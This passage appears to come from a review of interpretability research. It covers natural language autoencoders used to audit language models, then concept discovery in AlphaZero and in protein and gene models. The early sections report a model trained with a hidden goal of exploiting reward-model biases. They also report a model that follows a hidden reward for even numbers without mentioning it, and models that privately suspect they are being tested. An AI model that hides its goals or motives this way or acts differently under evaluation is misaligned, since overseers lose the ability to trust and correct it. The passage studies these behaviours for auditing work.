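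The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't. Claims about general themes were more often correct than claims about details, and true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at several positions in the text. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and check them by other methods.

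This helped them find a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples where someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

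### A second audit of the planted goal

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the model that exploits reward models and had an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate it with different combinations of tools. To succeed, the agent had to discover not just that the model behaved oddly, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, but that it had learned that this behaviour exploited documented flaws in reward models.

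Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the goal without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and read the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations from that answer. Some descriptions connected the chocolate to "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, whether or not the agent had training data. They revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

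When the agents could search only the first-stage training text, they often found the invented study almost immediately, and the natural language autoencoder gave no benefit. When they could also search the data from later training, they mostly looked there and did worse, but the autoencoder improved their success. It did not significantly increase the number of separate biases agents found.

The comparison with sparse autoencoders is not entirely equal. Both tools were trained on general text without the invented documents, but the verbaliser started as a copy of the model, which had already learned about the Oxford study. Given an activation about chocolate in a recipe, the verbaliser might mention reward models because of its own weights, even if the activation contained nothing about them. An auditor would still find out that the model had learned about the biases, but not whether it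 was using that information when it wrote the recipe. Researchers could test for this by giving the same verbaliser activations from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku processing the same recipe, since any mention of reward models would then have to come from the verbaliser.

The result also depended on the layer. Descriptions from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, but those from two thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases. The researchers had chosen the earlier layer because previous work had found a feature for reward-model bias there, a clue that someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not have.

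### A text can identify an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training objective itself. A description can score well if it lets the reconstructor find the right activation, even if it is wrong about what the activation does. In their example, a description says that the activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to identify the activation. If so, replacing the second with "the model is estimating the reader's social class" would lower the score little or not at all.

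Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how much individual claims contribute to the score. Removing a true claim about the text usually lowered the score more than removing a false one, although the pattern was noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that removing a false but related claim also lowered the score more than removing an unrelated one. This suggests that claims raise the score by bringing the reconstruction closer to the activation, whether or not they are true. The rate of false claims also stayed about the same throughout training. The test covered only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was doing with it.

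Interventions provide stronger evidence. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while hidden instructions offered a reward for even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description of one activation and ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two results to the model's activation, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

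Šekrst and Geld accept that this activation affects the choice of number but question whether it is a belief about rewards. The added difference might work like a new instruction that even numbers earn a penalty. They also point out that the evidence for the model's response came from watching its answers after the intervention, not from the reconstruction score.

The same question arises when the descriptions suggest that a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 50 positions in each of the model's answers and flagged an answer if the description of any position mentioned an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of answers were flagged, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. In 11 evaluations, rewriting the test prompts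 to look more realistic often lowered the rate and never raised it. Pushing the model's activations towards awareness of testing raised the rate, and pushing them away lowered it.

These checks show that the descriptions track something related to testing. But Šekrst and Geld note that an activation that encoded only how artificial a prompt looks would pass the same checks. Distinguishing the two would require artificial-looking prompts with good evidence that they are real, and realistic prompts with good evidence that they are tests.

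Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to suggest hypotheses and then checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld respond that this advice is hardest to follow for hidden goals, where the correct answer is usually unknown. They compare the problem to experiments in which people chose the more attractive of two photographs and researchers secretly swapped it for the other. Many participants then gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers knew these explanations were false because they had recorded the original choice. In the audit, researchers can likewise check the descriptions against the goal they planted, but they have no such record for an ordinary model.

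The language-switching fault shows that an audit can succeed even when no one has deliberately planted a fault, since the descriptions led researchers to faulty data they could inspect. But a goal that developed from many small training errors might leave no single document or group of examples to find.

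## Patterns in chess and protein models that people had not described

In the audits, researchers could check an explanation against the goal they had planted. But a network that outperforms every human expert may rely on patterns that no expert has described. Researchers then have no labels for training a probe and no known answer to check the probe's results against. They have looked for such patterns in AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself, and in models of proteins and genes.

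### Known chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an expected result for the game. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) probed AlphaZero's network for concepts that chess players already have, such as check, threats and king safety. They took some concepts from the evaluation code of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and programmed 116 more. For each concept, they trained linear probes on positions from human games, at every layer and at many points in the network's training.

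Many probes for chess concepts in AlphaZero did badly on the raw input and on the untrained network. Their accuracy often stayed low until about training step 32,000 of a million, then rose quickly. In the trained network, accuracy typically increased over the first ten layers and then levelled off. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it can't have copied these concepts from people.

A probe could predict a concept well without establishing that the network had the concept itself. The probe for Stockfish's overall score found something close to that score but not identical to it. It made some large errors, and in all 12 of the extreme cases where it favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen during an exchange. Stockfish leaves such exchanges to its search, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to look slightly ahead.

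The scores also didn't show what the network uses. McGrath and colleagues found that a simple formula based on the concepts could predict AlphaZero's expected result, and that the formula's values for the pieces approached those in chess books, but these findings are still correlations. They explain in the 2021 version of the paper why an intervention would be difficult. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check, so changing one concept on the board changes another. Editing the activations instead might push the network into a state it never normally reaches.

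Most of the patterns that McGrath and colleagues found without labels in later layers remained unexplained. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report a similar change with depth in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Probes decoded human concepts with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 percent in deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain patterns that players have no words for, or they may store familiar concepts in a form that the probes miss.

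### Getting a concept from a search

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts without naming them in advance. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions differed by 75 Elo rating points, so the stronger one should score about 61 percent against the other. The positions therefore probably involved something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

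For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several weaker ones. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separates them:

minimise Σ|vᵢ| subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the activation after t moves of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ is the one at the same point in a weaker line. Minimising the sum keeps most entries of v at zero. A vector of all zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a working version must exclude it, for example by requiring a minimum difference. If the preferred line works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

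Suppose the activations are (0.2, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.7) along the preferred line, and (0.4, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.1) along the weaker one. The second number is 0.6 higher in the preferred line both times, while the first is slightly lower. The simplest solution is a vector that uses only the second number. Other positions where this vector separates the preferred line from a weaker one become examples of the concept, which the researchers call prototypes.

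Finding such a vector is weak evidence of a concept. The layers that Schut and colleagues studied have 16,384 numbers, and a single search supplies far fewer comparisons, so some vector will nearly always fit. They reduced this problem by comparing the preferred line with several weaker ones, and then filtered the candidate vectors in two ways.

To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers took an earlier copy of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on less than 20 percent of the concept's prototypes, the positions that exemplify it. They trained this student to match the final version's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on others. As a control, they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. For the concepts they kept, training on prototypes helped more than training on random positions. It also helped more when the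 test positions were random, so some of the benefit was general chess skill rather than the concept. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

**Novelty.** The researchers ran AlphaZero's games and human games through the network and extracted the main directions of the activations from each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from equal numbers of directions:

novelty = error using directions from human games − error using directions from AlphaZero's games

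Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its novelty score was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates. Fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates passed both filters. A positive score means the concept's vector fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones. It can't show that no player has ever had the idea, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that judging novelty is partly subjective.

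### Teaching grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each received three or four concepts that no other player received, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. They first chose moves without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally worked on new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

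| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so several moves later White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the advance, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

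Successful teaching is evidence of a real pattern because the test puzzles are new. If a vector had grouped positions arbitrarily, seeing the solutions to some of them shouldn't help with the others. The test also works when nobody can put the pattern into words, as here. Schut and colleagues describe the concept in the bishop puzzle only loosely, as improving piece placement while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, and concede that it may not be obvious what its examples share.

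However, the improvement could have other causes. The paper describes no control group of players who saw unrelated solutions or none. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's answers, a grandmaster might start looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level already look for such moves. The later puzzles may also have been easier by chance, since the researchers divided the puzzles at random and each player saw only a few.

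The statistics are also weaker than reported. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the result statistically significant. But the usual formula can't give a standard error below about 0.3 for eight gains, three ties and two losses, all in whole puzzles. Even with that larger error, the average gain would probably be above zero, but the formula assumes that the concepts are independent, and each player contributed three or four of them. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

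Few players are this strong, so each could act as their own control. A grandmaster could solve puzzles for six concepts, study the solutions for three, and then solve new puzzles for all six. If scores rose equally for the studied and unstudied concepts, the grandmaster would have learned something general about AlphaZero's style.

Matching AlphaZero's move also doesn't necessarily mean finding the best one. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared the resulting networks' replies in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two gave one reply a probability of around 90 percent, and the other two strongly preferred a different one. Many experts consider the two moves equally good. A player could therefore learn a preference peculiar to one network, so it would be useful to check whether a concept also appears in networks from other training runs.

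### Missing labels in protein databases

Biologists can compare the patterns a model has learned with databases and experiments. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain, much as BERT predicts hidden words. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of the protein model ESM-2. They compared the autoencoders' features with 433 kinds of label in Swiss-Prot, an expert-reviewed database.

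A feature may respond to only two amino acids in a labelled region hundreds of amino acids long. Simon and Zou therefore counted a region as found if the feature responded anywhere in it, but counted every response outside such regions as an error. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a label, compared with 46 neurons. The autoencoder had 32 times as many features as the layer had neurons, so the proportions that matched are closer, at about 25 percent of features and 14 percent of neurons. The features still covered many more kinds of label, 143 compared with 15.

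Simon and Zou confirmed the matches on proteins they had not used to find them, because with so many features and labels, some would match by chance. They also shuffled the model's weights and trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model. The new autoencoders had hundreds of features for individual amino acids but none for the biological labels, so the matches to those labels depended on what ESM-2 had learned.

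Some apparent errors were due to labels missing from the Swiss-Prot database. One feature responds to a particular position in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had a Nudix label. Simon and Zou looked up the exception in another database, InterPro, which listed a Nudix motif for it. They confirmed a missing label for a region called peptidase S1 in the same way.

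The agreement with InterPro is better evidence than a plausible description of the feature, because InterPro did not depend on the autoencoder. But InterPro relies largely on computer models that recognise known protein families from their sequences. The agreement shows that Swiss-Prot had missed a label, but it does not show that anyone had tested the protein in a laboratory. Biologists had already described both patterns, so the feature identified new instances of them rather than new patterns.

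In a third case, Simon and Zou used a feature to suggest where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. One enzyme had labelled binding sites next to the amino acids that activated the feature, so the researchers proposed sites in similar places on enzymes without such labels. They say these predictions still need validation.

Simon and Zou also tested whether some features affect ESM-2's predictions. Three features respond to glycine, an amino acid, when it appears at every third position, as in collagen. Increasing these features at one glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Features that respond to any glycine affected only the position where the researchers changed them. This supports the view that the three features encode the repeating pattern, which biologists already knew.

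### Features without a known meaning

Fewer than 20 percent of InterPLM's features matched a Swiss-Prot label. The rest might detect unknown biological patterns or known ones that Swiss-Prot doesn't cover. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, a major database of short protein motifs contained only about 350 in 2025, because identifying one by experiment takes a lot of work.

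Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, compare features with more than 20 sources of labels and also check them against local protein structure. Adams and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, treat features that help with predictions but have no known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. Such a feature could help because it detects part of a mechanism, or because related proteins share both sequence patterns and the property being predicted.

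Experiments can separate these explanations. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* studies small antibody fragments and their melting temperatures, at which they lose their shape. Some features associated with high melting temperatures respond to known stabilising factors, such as certain chemical bonds. Others respond to amino acids that nobody had identified as stabilising. To test one of these amino acids, researchers could replace it and measure the new melting temperature. They should also replace an equally common amino acid that the feature does not respond to, because many changes make a protein less stable.

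### Outside tests and simpler explanations

Even a feature with a convincing label may work less well on new data. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes a sparse autoencoder feature from Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, that appeared to detect prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. The benchmark *LAMBDA* later tested this feature on other genomes. It marked prophages clearly in some, but in others it responded to unrelated DNA or gave a noisy signal, so its label was too simple. Its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, compared with 0.680 for a neural network classifier based on Evo 2.

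A stronger warning comes from scGPT and Geneformer, two models that learn from measurements of gene activity in individual cells. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined more than 107,000 features in the two models. Many matched known biology, such as groups of genes that work together or proteins that interact, but the features contained little information about which genes control which others. Genes that work together are often active in the same cells, so a model could learn to group them without learning what switches them on.

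Garg cites an audit by Kendiukhov (2026) that reached a similar conclusion about the models' attention patterns. The patterns seemed to reflect biological structure but added nothing beyond simple statistics about each gene.

Garg also tested scGPT directly. A gene's measured activity varies between cells partly because the cells differ and partly because the measurement is noisy. For a gene with average activity λ, the variance in one cell is

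λ(1/d + b)

where d measures how thoroughly the researchers sequenced that cell, and b measures real biological variation. Garg used predictions from d alone as the floor and found that scGPT encoded the biological variation only partially.
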